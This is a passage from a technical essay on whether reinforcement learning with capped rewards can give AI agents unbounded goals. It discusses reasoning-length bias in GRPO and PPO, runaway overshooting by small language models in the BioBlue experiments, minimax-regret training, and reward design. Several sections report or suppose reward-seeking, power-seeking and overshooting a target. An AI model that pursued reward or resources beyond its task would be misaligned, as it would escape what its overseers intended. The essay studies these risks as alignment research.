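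Coding agents are the closest parallel to the instruction "pass the tests". *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) compared Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5 on real software problems. For all three, token use rose sharply in failed runs, which suggests that they lacked an effective way to stop early. But an agent that hasn't passed its tests still has a reason to continue, so its persistence doesn't indicate an unbounded goal. The number of files an agent changes after its tests have passed would be a more relevant measure.

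### Length that comes from the training algorithm

Answers might also grow because of how the algorithm spreads credit over their tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues identified such a length bias in GRPO. In its usual form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. With the advantages from the earlier example, the weight on each token is as follows.

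| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens | Weight per token, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.58 | 0.00058 | 0.00014 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −0.00173 | −0.00043 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives only a quarter of the penalty that a token of the short one does. Among right answers, the bias favors short ones. A model that is often wrong could therefore drift towards long wrong answers even if longer reasoning never helped it. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing in this way, and the model reasoned about as well as before.

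It's unclear how much this contributed to R1-Zero. The original description of GRPO includes the division, but the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and doesn't show it.

DeepSeek's choice of GRPO over PPO, an older method, may also have encouraged longer answers. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token, based on how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself. These penalties add up, so longer answers tend to lose more reward. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's version may keep answers from growing, which would make it an unintended length penalty, similar to a small penalty on each move an apple-gathering agent makes.

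PPO has a possible length bias of its own. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that negative rewards can make answers longer. Credit for the final reward fades by a factor λ with each token further from the end. If we ignore the critic's estimates, an answer with T tokens and a final reward R has an average credit per token of

(R / T) × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1)) = (R / T) × (1 − λ^T) / (1 − λ)

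Open-source versions of PPO usually set λ = 0.95. A wrong answer with a reward of −1 then gets an average credit per token of about −0.20 if it is 100 tokens long and −0.02 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so the longer answer is penalized less per token. For a right answer with a reward of 1, the signs reverse and the shorter answer gets more credit per token. With λ = 1, the average equals the reward at any length, so this bias disappears.

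On this account, answers grow because the model trains on many problems it can't solve. Fatemi and colleagues trained models a second time on a small set of problems that the models could solve at least some of the time, and the answers became shorter without losing accuracy. Under the PPO formula, a reward of 0 for wrong answers would not make answers longer. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a wrong answer gets a negative advantage whenever another answer in the group is right.

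### Telling the explanations apart

A model may reason longer because longer reasoning earns reward, because the training algorithm favors longer responses among those that fail, or because the model has acquired a general preference for reasoning. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where answers should grow | What should stop the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning earns reward | where longer answers are right more often | tasks that need little reasoning |
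| The algorithm favors long failures | mainly in wrong answers | correcting the loss, or using solvable problems |
| A general preference for reasoning | also on questions the model always solves | a cost for length |

The passage-ranking results fit the first explanation. The finding that wrong answers are longer fits the second, but it could also arise because hard questions lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would control for difficulty.

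The best test for a general preference for longer reasoning would use questions that the model has always solved. When all 16 answers to a question are right, GRPO reinforces none of them over the others, so any growth in their length must come from what the model learned on other questions. Researchers could mix such questions into training, use a loss without a length bias, and track the length of the answers. If the answers grew longer, the model would have extended a tendency to reason more to questions where doing so brought no extra reward.

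This could still be ordinary caution about errors. Researchers could check by telling the trained model that a reliable checker has confirmed its answer and seeing whether it continues. They could also raise the token limit and see whether the excess grows with it. The same test would distinguish a fixed routine like Gopher's from an unbounded goal.

None of the studies above combines these tests. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the final model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, although it still overthinks some simple questions. The model has therefore learned something about how much reasoning a question needs, even though its main training reward for math did not penalize length.

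### Keeping quantities near a target

Reasoning models have no stated target for length, but in the BioBlue experiments Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave explicit targets for other quantities to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each of four text-based tasks. At every step it read the current numbers, replied with one or two whole numbers, and then saw its reward and the new situation.

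- In the sustainability task, the model harvests potatoes, and more grow back if it leaves more in the ground.
- In single-objective homeostasis, it keeps one bodily quantity near a target by deciding how much to consume.
- In multi-objective homeostasis, it does this for two independent quantities.
- In the balancing task, it divides up to ten units per step between two totals, and each total earns less as it grows.

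Homeostasis means keeping an internal condition within a healthy range. With two quantities, each has a target of 100 and changes according to

new level = old level + amount consumed + random change

The random changes in the published runs were mostly between −7 and 5. Food was unlimited. The model couldn't consume a negative amount, so if a level was too high, the model could only stop consuming and wait.

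The reward is a two-sided target with some tolerance. If x is the level and h is the tolerance, there is no penalty as long as

|x − 100| ≤ h

The model received a separate reward for each quantity, so the feedback showed which one was off. The correct policy is simple. When a quantity is below 100, the model should consume roughly what is missing, and otherwise it should consume nothing.

With one quantity, both models mostly succeeded. Failures were rare and didn't escalate. With two, both models sometimes pushed one quantity far beyond its target, often after a long stretch of acceptable behavior. Three of GPT-4o mini's runs show different forms of this:

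| Type of run | What happened | Amount above target after step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | balanced for about 40 steps, then consumed 3 to 10 units of the second quantity at a time | 227 |
| Repetitive | already 32 above target at step 67, then consumed about 5 units again and again | 131 |
| Accelerating | consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 325 | 10,978 |

In the accelerating run, the model kept the first quantity under control. At step 99, that quantity was six units below its target, while the second was 10,984 above its own. The model then consumed exactly six units of the first and none of the second. It could still detect and correct a deviation, so a general loss of competence doesn't explain the run.

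The escalation was also strangely orderly. The model stopped consuming when the first quantity needed attention, then resumed at the next multiple of five. It consumed 80 units at step 45, none at step 46, and 85 at step 47. The amounts from 15 to 325, in steps of five, add up to 10,710, nearly all of the final excess. The instructions set no maximum, so a model maximizing consumption could have requested a million units at once, but this pattern looks much more like the continuation of a number sequence.

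The balancing task produced similar sequences. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units 5–5, then 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1. After two more steps at 9–1, it reached 10–0 and stayed there until step 100, with totals of 1,076 and 154. In another run, GPT-4o mini went from 5–5 to 0–10 in six steps and stayed there, even though its instructions included a hint that balance is beneficial. The hint improved performance but didn't prevent every failure.

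### Why the runs escalated

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four hypotheses. The first is self-imitation, meaning that the model may increasingly choose its actions by continuing its recent pattern instead of following its instructions. This fits the orderly sequences well. It also fits an observation by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually don't recover once they have started such a pattern, because every repetition adds another example to the history. Another version of the abstract by Pihlakas and Kuriakose gives only this hypothesis, but leaves open why the failure is confined to tasks with several objectives. The single-quantity runs were just as long and repetitive, but they mostly went well.

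A second possibility is that models fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning normally treats more reward as better and models have to learn any exception. Of the four possibilities, this is the closest to the worry about capped objectives. But GPT-4o mini underharvested late in one run of the sustainability task. The potato stock stood at 20 for many steps while the model cycled through harvests of two, three and four, although it could have taken more without a lasting loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku did overharvest, but Pihlakas and colleagues note that it never used up the stock.

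The upward direction of the runaways is also weaker evidence for maximizing than it seems. A rising sequence can continue indefinitely, but the models couldn't consume less than zero, so a falling sequence such as 15, 10, 5 has to end at 0. After that the model would appear to neglect the quantity, which also happened in some runs. Random continuation of patterns would therefore produce some very large excesses and no equally large shortages, even if the models had no preference for more.

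The third hypothesis concerns the way training combines several rewards. If developers simply add them up, a model can often do well by concentrating on one. A split of 10–0 has the same sum as 5–5. With diminishing returns, for example a reward equal to the square root of each amount, the results differ:

√10 + √0 ≈ 3.16 and √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47

A model used to simply adding rewards might therefore miss the value of balance. This could explain the 10–0 splits, but not the accelerating run. A quantity thousands of units above its target incurs a penalty, and the excess doesn't help the other quantity because the two are independent. That policy is therefore bad even when the two rewards are added.

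Finally, long and monotonous tasks might shift a model's internal state towards erratic behavior. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to stress, boredom or fatigue in people, but warn against taking the comparison too literally. They did not examine the models' internal states, so this is the least tested of the four.

A fairly easy experiment could separate self-imitation from the other explanations. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes shortening the message history or showing the model only the current state, which is enough information to choose the right action. If the runaways disappear, the history was probably causing them. If a model that sees only a hugely inflated level still adds to it, self-imitation can't be the explanation. Pihlakas also suggests inserting runaway steps into the history of a healthy run to see whether the model continues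 them. The plan does not report results.

### How far BioBlue supports the worry

The published runs are selected examples, and the paper gives no failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would hide the interesting patterns, because each run goes wrong at a different step and either quantity can escalate. That is a fair objection to averaging the levels, but researchers could still count how many runs escalate. Pihlakas later proposed a rule for this that flags a run after a set number of consecutive steps of maximizing. The raw logs are public, so others could do the count. With ten runs per model, the resulting rate would be imprecise. If five escalated, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 19 to 81 percent.

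A bigger limitation is that the rewards were only text in a conversation and never changed the networks. The runs show that a model can overshoot a target even when it receives feedback about the excess, but not whether training on capped rewards, uncapped rewards or ordinary text prediction caused that tendency. Researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts to a model before and after reinforcement learning. If the model also continued 15, 20, 25 with 30 before reinforcement learning, reward training would not be needed to explain the escalation.

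Nobody appears to have repeated BioBlue on newer models. Three Laws, the research group through which Pihlakas now publishes, lists posts up to July 2026, including a research agenda for training with diminishing returns, but no new round of these tests. The task might be trivial for a reasoning model, which only has to subtract the target from the current level before each action. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that such models could be especially prone to self-imitation, because they often go over the same problem repeatedly while reasoning. If so, a runaway chain of "wait" and "alternatively" might have the same cause as the sequence that ended at 325.

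## Which training episodes teach a policy to stop

Designers can change the training episodes while leaving a capped reward as it is. In Monster Gridworld, agents learned not to collect surplus shields when their training episodes continued after the monsters were gone, even though the reward stayed the same. To plan such training, designers need to know how common the episodes that teach an agent to stop must be, and what must happen in them.

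### How common distinguishing episodes have to be

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, and the agent learned to ignore the coin. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying percentages of levels. They tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it ran to the end without the coin. Random placement in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The reward was the same in every version, so the improvement came only from changing where the coin was placed during training.

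Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level missed it less often in the test than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Their networks therefore already responded to the coin a little, and the random levels may have strengthened that response. A network with no trace of a stopping rule would have no such response for training to strengthen.

Random placement helped less when it stayed within a narrow range. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random inside a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway, so it probably loses little reward. Training in an orchard where surplus apples barely reduce the reward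 would be a similarly weak correction.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* included much smaller shares of distinguishing levels in training. In its three games, a mouse moves around a 15-by-15 grid, and each game has distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. The researchers mixed distinguishing levels into training at shares from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent as baselines, then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

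| Game | Proxy goal works | Proxy goal usually fails | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws every batch of levels from the same fixed mix. When distinguishing levels were too rare, the agents still did well on the common levels, but they scored highly by the proxy goal and poorly by the intended goal on the distinguishing ones. Training for substantially longer made the agents only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish.

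A mouse that ignores the cheese can lose at most the whole reward in a distinguishing level, so if such levels make up 1 percent of training, it loses at most 0.01 on average. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training at that share still produced mice that ignored the cheese, so the tolerance of 0.01 in the earlier orchard calculations is plausible for small agents. But the size of the loss can't be the only factor, because a mouse that misses the cheese loses the same reward in both cheese games, yet the share of distinguishing levels needed to train out the proxy differed by a factor of ten. Some proxies are presumably easier to unlearn than others, and nobody knows how hard "more apples" would be.

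The failures were also a matter of degree. When the cheese was placed in 122 different positions in one maze layout from Cheese in the Corner, the mouse reached it in more positions after training with larger shares or better methods. An apple gatherer might similarly learn to stop in orchards that resemble the training orchards where overshooting lowered its reward, but overshoot in others.

Keys and Chests is the closest of the three games to a capped reward, because surplus keys open nothing. But a mouse can use only three keys in a maze with three keys and ten chests, or in one with ten keys and three chests. Agents trained on a mixture of the two could therefore have passed the test by learning to collect three keys rather than to match the number of keys to the number of chests. A maze with ten keys and six chests would distinguish the two rules.

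### Letting an adversary choose the episodes

Ordinary training averages over all episodes, so rare ones have little influence. Minimax regret replaces the average with the worst case. It works like a game between the agent and an adversary, an algorithm that selects the training episodes:

1. The agent has some policy.
2. The adversary looks for the mix of episodes in which that policy has the highest regret, meaning that it falls furthest short of the best possible return.
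3. The agent trains on that mix and improves.
4. The adversary looks for a new mix, and so on.

To do well in this game, the agent needs low regret in every episode the adversary can select, even those that are rare in the original mix.

In the three orchards from earlier, the greedy policy has regret only in the third, where each surplus apple lowers the reward by 0.05. The adversary would always train the policy there, however rare such orchards are in the ordinary mix, and the policy's regret would be 0.35 until it changed. The policy that stops at five has no regret for the adversary to exploit in any of the three orchards.

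Theorem 2 of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this into a guarantee. Suppose training ends with a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Then the policy's average return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of episodes it meets there. The proof is short. The adversary could have selected the deployment mix, so

regret in deployment ≤ worst-case regret ≤ lowest achievable worst-case regret + ε

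If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is then 0, which leaves only ε in the bound on loss. With ε = 0.01, the average loss after deployment is at most 0.01, compared with the 0.35 that a greedy policy could lose after ordinary training.

The guarantee depends on the paper's assumptions that the adversary can produce the relevant episodes and that the reward is correct in them. If the agent can't see everything that matters about a level, the bound loosens by the regret that no single policy could avoid.

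An adversary that looks for episodes with a low return could select orchards without any apples, where every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing. The researchers show that training of this kind can still produce the wrong goal when some levels offer little return to any policy. Looking for high regret instead avoids the problem because an empty orchard has a regret of zero.

### Two practical versions

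No real adversary can search every possible mix, so the experiments used two existing approximations. One of them, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a collection of the levels with the highest estimated regret. It sometimes draws new levels from the ordinary mix and estimates the agent's regret on them, and at other times trains the agent on levels from the collection. PLR can therefore repeat a rare level many times, but only after drawing it by chance.

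The other method, ACCEL, does the same and also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on. These edits can turn one rare level into many similar ones. In the main experiments, the researchers restricted the edits so they never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, and therefore of the best possible return. The researchers tried a precise version, which solved each level with a graph algorithm, and a cruder one based on experience:

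estimated regret = highest return ever achieved in the level − average return of the current policy

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate produced correct behavior when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. Ordinary training failed at that share. ACCEL with precise estimates was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. It could also prevent goal misgeneralization when the original mix had no distinguishing levels, provided its edits could create them.

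In Keys and Chests, however, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the cruder estimate. A mouse rarely gets a high return by chance in a maze with only three chests. If it has never done well there, its highest recorded return is low, and the level looks as though the mouse has mastered it. Regret is easier to detect in mazes with ten chests, because the mouse is more likely to do well by chance. The adversary therefore selects the wrong levels. ACCEL's ability to copy levels seems to have made this worse, because it pushed the adversary further from the right levels than PLR did.

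The same thing could happen in an orchard where each surplus apple lowers the score by 0.05. If an agent has always taken all twelve apples, its best score and its current average are both 0.65, so its estimated regret is 0, while its true regret is 0.35. The estimate would match the true regret only if the agent had stopped at five at least once, perhaps by accident.

Capped rewards help here because designers often know the best possible score without searching for it. In any orchard where the agent can reliably get five apples without penalty, the maximum return is 1, so the regret is 1 minus the agent's return. Designers would still have to check which orchards meet this condition. If they assumed a maximum of 1 in an orchard with four apples, where the true maximum is 0.8, the measured regret would never fall below 0.2. The adversary might then fill the training with orchards that have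 too few apples. For coding tasks, a stored solution that passes the tests would show that full marks are possible.

### What an adversary would do under a flat cap

If collecting surplus apples never lowers the reward, the greedy policy has no regret in any orchard, so even an adversary that could build any orchard would find no fault with it. Theorem 2 still holds, but it guarantees only that the policy scores well on the capped reward, which the greedy policy does.

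Selecting levels for high regret could even make the problem worse. A clumsy agent often falls short of five apples in a poor orchard, so its regret there is high. In a rich orchard it can get all five despite its mistakes, so its regret is close to zero. PLR would therefore keep the poor orchards and drop the rich ones. Like the key gatherer of 2022, the agent would then spend most of its training in places where getting more is always right, with fewer chances to learn that a sixth apple earns nothing. This follows from how PLR selects levels, but the published experiments did not involve a free surplus, so they don't show how strong the effect would be.

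Designers who want to use an adversary therefore have to penalize excess first. If some baskets split under the ninth apple, even a very small number of them might be enough, because the adversary can find and repeat them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues that this approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, since a better adversary is better at finding or constructing the rare situations that matter. Even a better adversary couldn't remove the policy described earlier that takes surplus apples only when there is no penalty, because that policy has no regret in any episode.

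If designers can't produce even one distinguishing episode before deployment, the paper points to work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and can choose to ask an expert, for a penalty. An apple gatherer of this kind might ask what to do when it first enters an orchard of a hundred trees. That could prevent a large overshoot even if the agent hasn't learned the limit.

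### Features of episodes that favor the limit

A penalty for excess affects training only if the agent incurs it. Five features of the episodes make the agent more likely to incur it or make the limit easier to learn. The evidence for these features varies, and none of it comes from an agent whose objective has a flat cap.

| Feature | What it lets the agent learn | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
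| Abundance as well as scarcity | that there can be too much | direct for costly surplus: Keys and Chests needed about 10% of levels with too many keys |
| Time left after the threshold | what to do once it has enough | direct for costly surplus: longer episodes in Monster Gridworld |
| Enough skill to overshoot | that excess has a cost | indirect: the tree chopper learned restraint only after it could fell whole forests |
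| Thresholds that vary and are visible | to stop at the limit, whatever it is | indirect: the maze with a growing cheese region |
| Gambles that a capped goal declines | that a surplus isn't worth a risk | indirect: language models trained on gambles, without a cap |

**Abundance and time** depend on each other. Suppose the agent needs eight moves to pick an apple. It gets its fifth on move 40 and would get a sixth on move 48. If the episode lasts 45 moves, the agent can't collect a surplus, even in an orchard with a thousand apples. If it lasts 100 moves, the agent has time to pick seven more after the fifth.

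Many training environments, including Brown and Young's mazes and CoinRun, end the episode as soon as the agent succeeds. This is efficient, but the agent never has to decide what to do after success. Similarly, if a coding environment closes once the tests pass, the model gets no practice in leaving working code alone. Designers could let the agent end the episode itself with a "finished" action, so that training could reinforce stopping.

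**Skill** determines how often the agent is in a position to take too much. Suppose it has the same chance p of finding each next apple before time runs out. It then gets at least six with probability p⁶, as long as the orchard has enough apples:

| Chance of finding each next apple | Chance of getting at least six |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 94% |

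If surplus apples are penalized in 10 percent of the orchards, a beginner with p = 0.5 incurs the penalty in only 0.16 percent of episodes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward function ever evaluates.

Lack of skill can also reverse the effect of a penalty. For example, an agent might make four attempts in an orchard where each apple beyond five lowers its score by 0.05. In two attempts, it picks as many as it can and gets seven and nine apples, which score 0.9 and 0.8. In the other two, it aims for five.

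| Result when aiming for five | Average score, aiming for five | Average score, greedy | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets 3 and 5 apples | 0.80 | 0.85 | greed |
| gets 5 and 5 apples | 1.00 | 0.85 | stopping |

While the agent is unreliable, aiming above the cap makes it less likely to fall short, and that benefit can outweigh the downside of the surplus, so training favors stopping at the cap only after the agent has become fairly reliable.

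This calculation is a simple case of the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. It splits the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait as it is passed on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a language model learning to solve grade-school math problems through GRPO. The researchers tracked features of the model's internal activity over 20 updates and held their scores fixed, so that any change in the average came from selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, but the size and time course of the change could vary between features.

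The correlation can also shift during training. For the apple gatherer, it would change sign once the agent became reliable, but by then greed may be well established. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise predicts that the final outcome depends on both how strongly training selects a pattern and how likely the pattern was to begin with. If early preferences persist as they did in Brown and Young's mazes, late episodes in which a surplus lowers reward might have to counteract a habit that formed when greed was useful.

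Designers could try to teach agents earlier in training that more apples are sometimes worse by starting some episodes with apples already in the basket. An agent that starts with seven can't fall short, and every apple it picks lowers its score, so it could learn this even before it is good at picking apples. It is uncertain whether this would work. When Metoyer started agents next to their goal early in training, they developed persistent repeats about as often as before.

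**Varying thresholds** make shortcuts less useful. If the target is always five apples, an agent can learn to pick for 40 moves and then rest, or to stop when the basket looks a certain way. These rules fail when the next target is three apples or twenty. The variation probably has to be wide, as it did for the cheese. Suppose an agent loses 0.05 reward for each surplus apple and always takes the largest number it might need. If targets are spread evenly from 4 to 6, it takes 6 every time and loses 0.05 on average. If they are spread evenly from 1 to 30, it takes 30 every time, so its average surplus is 14.5 apples and its average loss is about 0.73.

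The agent also has to see the target, because a hidden one can make overshoot the best policy. Say the limit is three or eight with equal probability, the agent can't tell which, and it gets no feedback until the end. Its average scores are

stopping at three: (1 + 3/8) / 2 ≈ 0.69

stopping at eight: (0.75 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.88

The best choice is to take eight apples every time, even though half the tasks need only three. An agent trained this way learns to take as much as any task might need. If it could see the limit, it could score 1 every time. Reasoning models are in a somewhat similar position, since they don't know in advance how much reasoning a question needs.

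**Gambles** can penalize greed even when surplus apples are free, as the rotten tree did, but they need some care when an adversary selects the episodes. In an orchard with only a rotten tree, for example, the agent gets either twenty apples or none and has no safe alternative. Its highest return is 1 and its average return is 0.5, so the cruder estimate of its regret would be 0.5, although no agent could do better. An adversary using this estimate might fill the training with lotteries that can't teach the agent anything. Because the designers set the odds, they can avoid this by calculating the best expected return exactly.

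### When variety favors "more"

Most of this advice calls for more varied training, but variety can also help a general preference for more to spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying how training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. The paper is mainly about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and acts on that.

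With a fixed amount of computing power, training in more environments leaves less practice in each. If the budget is a million episodes, an agent with ten environments can practice 100,000 times in each and learn rules that suit each one. With a thousand environments, it gets only 1,000 episodes in each, but it can still use all million to practice a strategy that works everywhere.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, examines this competition in more detail. In every attempt, the model either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on which one pulls ahead during training. The essay identifies three influences:

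- The skill gap is how much better the general approach performs at the start.
- Learnability is how quickly each approach improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much practice in one environment helps in others.

In a single environment, the local skill can dominate if it improves fast enough. With more environments, the general approach can overtake it because it gets practice in all of them. The rarer the general approach is at the start, the more environments training needs before this happens, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by one approach doesn't help with the other. It proposes experiments on small models to check whether these are the right quantities to measure.

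According to the essay, much of its discussion could also apply to instrumental power-seeking (gaining power or resources because they help with other goals). A general preference for "more" is closely related. In the toy model, variety would favor this preference under three conditions.

Training on a capped objective can instill an unbounded goal only if, early in training, pursuing "more" has an advantage over rules that stop at the cap. It has this advantage when tasks are hard enough that the agent usually falls short of the cap, because an agent that never reaches the cap gains nothing from knowing where it is.

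The tendency also has to transfer. A habit of grabbing round red objects won't help a mouse that needs keys. A tendency to get plenty of whatever the task needs would help in both games, but the agent first has to work out what that is, which a small network may not be able to do. Language models can transfer such tendencies more easily because reasoning for longer or running another check is much the same action in a math problem and a coding task.

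For training to instill an unbounded proxy goal, excess must also go unpenalized in most environments. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a sandbox, an artificial environment for training or testing agents, in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. In every situation, the scorer rewards the action that completes the task. A thousand such sandboxes would provide plenty of variety but no episode in which doing too much lowers the score.

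The rule "find out how much the task requires and stop there" can also be general, since it works for apples, keys and lines of code. If many environments state a target and penalize excess, variety no longer gives a rule of taking more a special advantage, and the rewards favor stopping. Suppose the full reward is 1, and taking everything lowers it by 0.35 in half of the environments and by nothing in the rest. A skilled agent that always takes everything averages 0.825, while one that reads the target and stops there averages 1. Variety would then mainly discourage rules tied to one number, such as always stopping at five. The stopping rule may still be slower to learn, since the agent has to find the target and keep count.

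It isn't clear how strongly reinforcement learning pushes real language models towards general strategies. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught a model what its grader likes and what someone else, such as its users, likes, then measured whom the model tried to please. They found that reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so we can't tell whether variety caused the different results. Both studies also measured whom a model tries to please, and a model could please its grader by stopping at five.

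## Rewards and instructions that make excess count

If a surplus never lowers an agent's reward, changing the training episodes can't teach the agent to stop. Designers then have to put the limit in the reward, the agent's instructions or the rule it uses to choose actions. The evidence here is more direct than for flat caps, because several teams have trained language models under length limits and then loosened those limits.

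### Two-sided targets and explicit costs

Suppose an agent that brings home n apples earns

r(n) = min(n, 5)/5 − c × max(n − 5, 0)

The next apple is worth 0.2 while the agent has fewer than five, and −c after that.

| Apples | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.4 |

With c = 0, every stopping point from five upwards is equally good, but any positive c makes five the single best stopping point. At c = 0.2 the reward equals 1 − |n − 5|/5, a two-sided target under which each missing or surplus apple reduces the reward by the same amount.

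This holds only if the agent knows its count. Say that some apples are rotten inside and the agent can't tell which. If P is the probability that it still has fewer than five good apples, one more good apple changes the expected reward by

0.2 × P − c × (1 − P)

which is positive as long as P is above c / (0.2 + c). With c = 0.2, the agent should stop once it probably has enough. With c = 0.05, it should go on until the risk of falling short is down to 20 percent, so a small penalty still favors some overshoot.

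A penalty for effort is different because it starts with the first apple. At 0.05 per apple, the penalty for a full attempt at five is 0.25. Under the step reward, a beginner that makes such attempts and succeeds less than a quarter of the time would score better by staying at home, and may learn to do so.

*LACONIC* (2026) trains language models without requiring designers to guess the right penalty for long answers. Designers set a budget for the average answer length, and the method adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. With budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, a math model's average answer length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. Individual answers can still be much longer than the budget, because it limits only the average.

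The main objection to two-sided targets is that they may replace a desire for more apples with a desire for more certainty. Extra apples now lower the reward, so instead of collecting spares in case it miscounted, the agent has to recount the basket or guard it against anyone who might add or remove an apple. As with a reasoning model's repeated checks, each recount helps less than the last but still helps. If there is a 10 percent chance that the count is off by one, which would lower the reward by 0.2, and each recount halves that chance, the recounts add 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on to the expected reward.

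Giving full reward for anything from four to six apples would help because small errors would no longer matter, but larger errors would still be possible. Penalizing the effort of checking stops the repeated recounting. With a penalty of 0.001 per recount, the agent should stop after the fourth. However, a capable agent might avoid the penalty by having a helper do the recounting, unless the designers count the helper's effort too.

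No experiment seems to have tested whether agents trained on two-sided targets take extreme measures to make sure they have met them. An agent in a simple gridworld cannot recount or hire a helper, so the objection mostly concerns more capable systems. The closest evidence comes from language models trained to write to an exact length, discussed below.

### Diminishing returns and competing goals

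Another idea is to give the agent several goals that compete for its time, and to make each goal matter less as the agent satisfies it. Suppose an agent can use each unit of time to pick one apple or water one tree. With a for apples and w for watered trees, its best plans are as follows.

| Reward | Best plan with 12 units of time | Best plan with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| a + 0.9w | 12 apples, 0 trees | 100 apples, 0 trees |
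| √a, nothing for watering | 12 apples, 0 trees | 100 apples, 0 trees |
| √a + √w | 6 apples, 6 trees | 50 apples, 50 trees |
| min(a, 5) + 0.5w | 5 apples, 7 trees | 5 apples, 95 trees |

Competition alone doesn't help in the first row, because the agent puts all its time into whichever goal pays slightly better. In the second row, diminishing returns don't help by themselves, because even a nearly worthless apple is better than nothing. In the third row, the two together make the agent balance its goals, but they don't limit how many apples it takes, and it takes 50 when it has the time. It also has a reason to get more time or a faster arm, since either would serve both goals.

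The combination of goals in the last row does limit the agent to five apples, because the agent can always earn more reward by watering. The excess has moved from apples to watering, so a cap on watering would bring the original problem back. A combination of goals can therefore limit one quantity, but only if the agent can always increase some other part of the reward.

The language models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's balancing task drifted to lopsided splits despite having both, but they had never trained on those rewards.

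*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) trained models with competing tasks. A model might have to solve three math problems in a single response of at most 5,120 tokens. No token is penalized individually, but a model that uses 4,000 tokens on the first problem has only 1,120 left for the other two. This method worked substantially better than explicit length penalties, and the shorter reasoning carried over to problems given one at a time. Each problem had a right-or-wrong reward, which is the sharpest form of diminishing returns. Such a reward doesn't discourage extra tokens by itself, but the shared limit did.

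### A limit that costs the whole answer

The most direct evidence that training can instill a limit comes from token caps, which developers use to save computing power. A model that reaches the cap before answering receives no reward for that attempt. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small reasoning models on math problems under such caps, then gave them competition problems with caps 8 to 16 times as large.

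| Model | Cap in training | Room in the test | Average length before training | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | 64,000 | 27,320 | 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | 64,000 | 27,320 | 6,220 |
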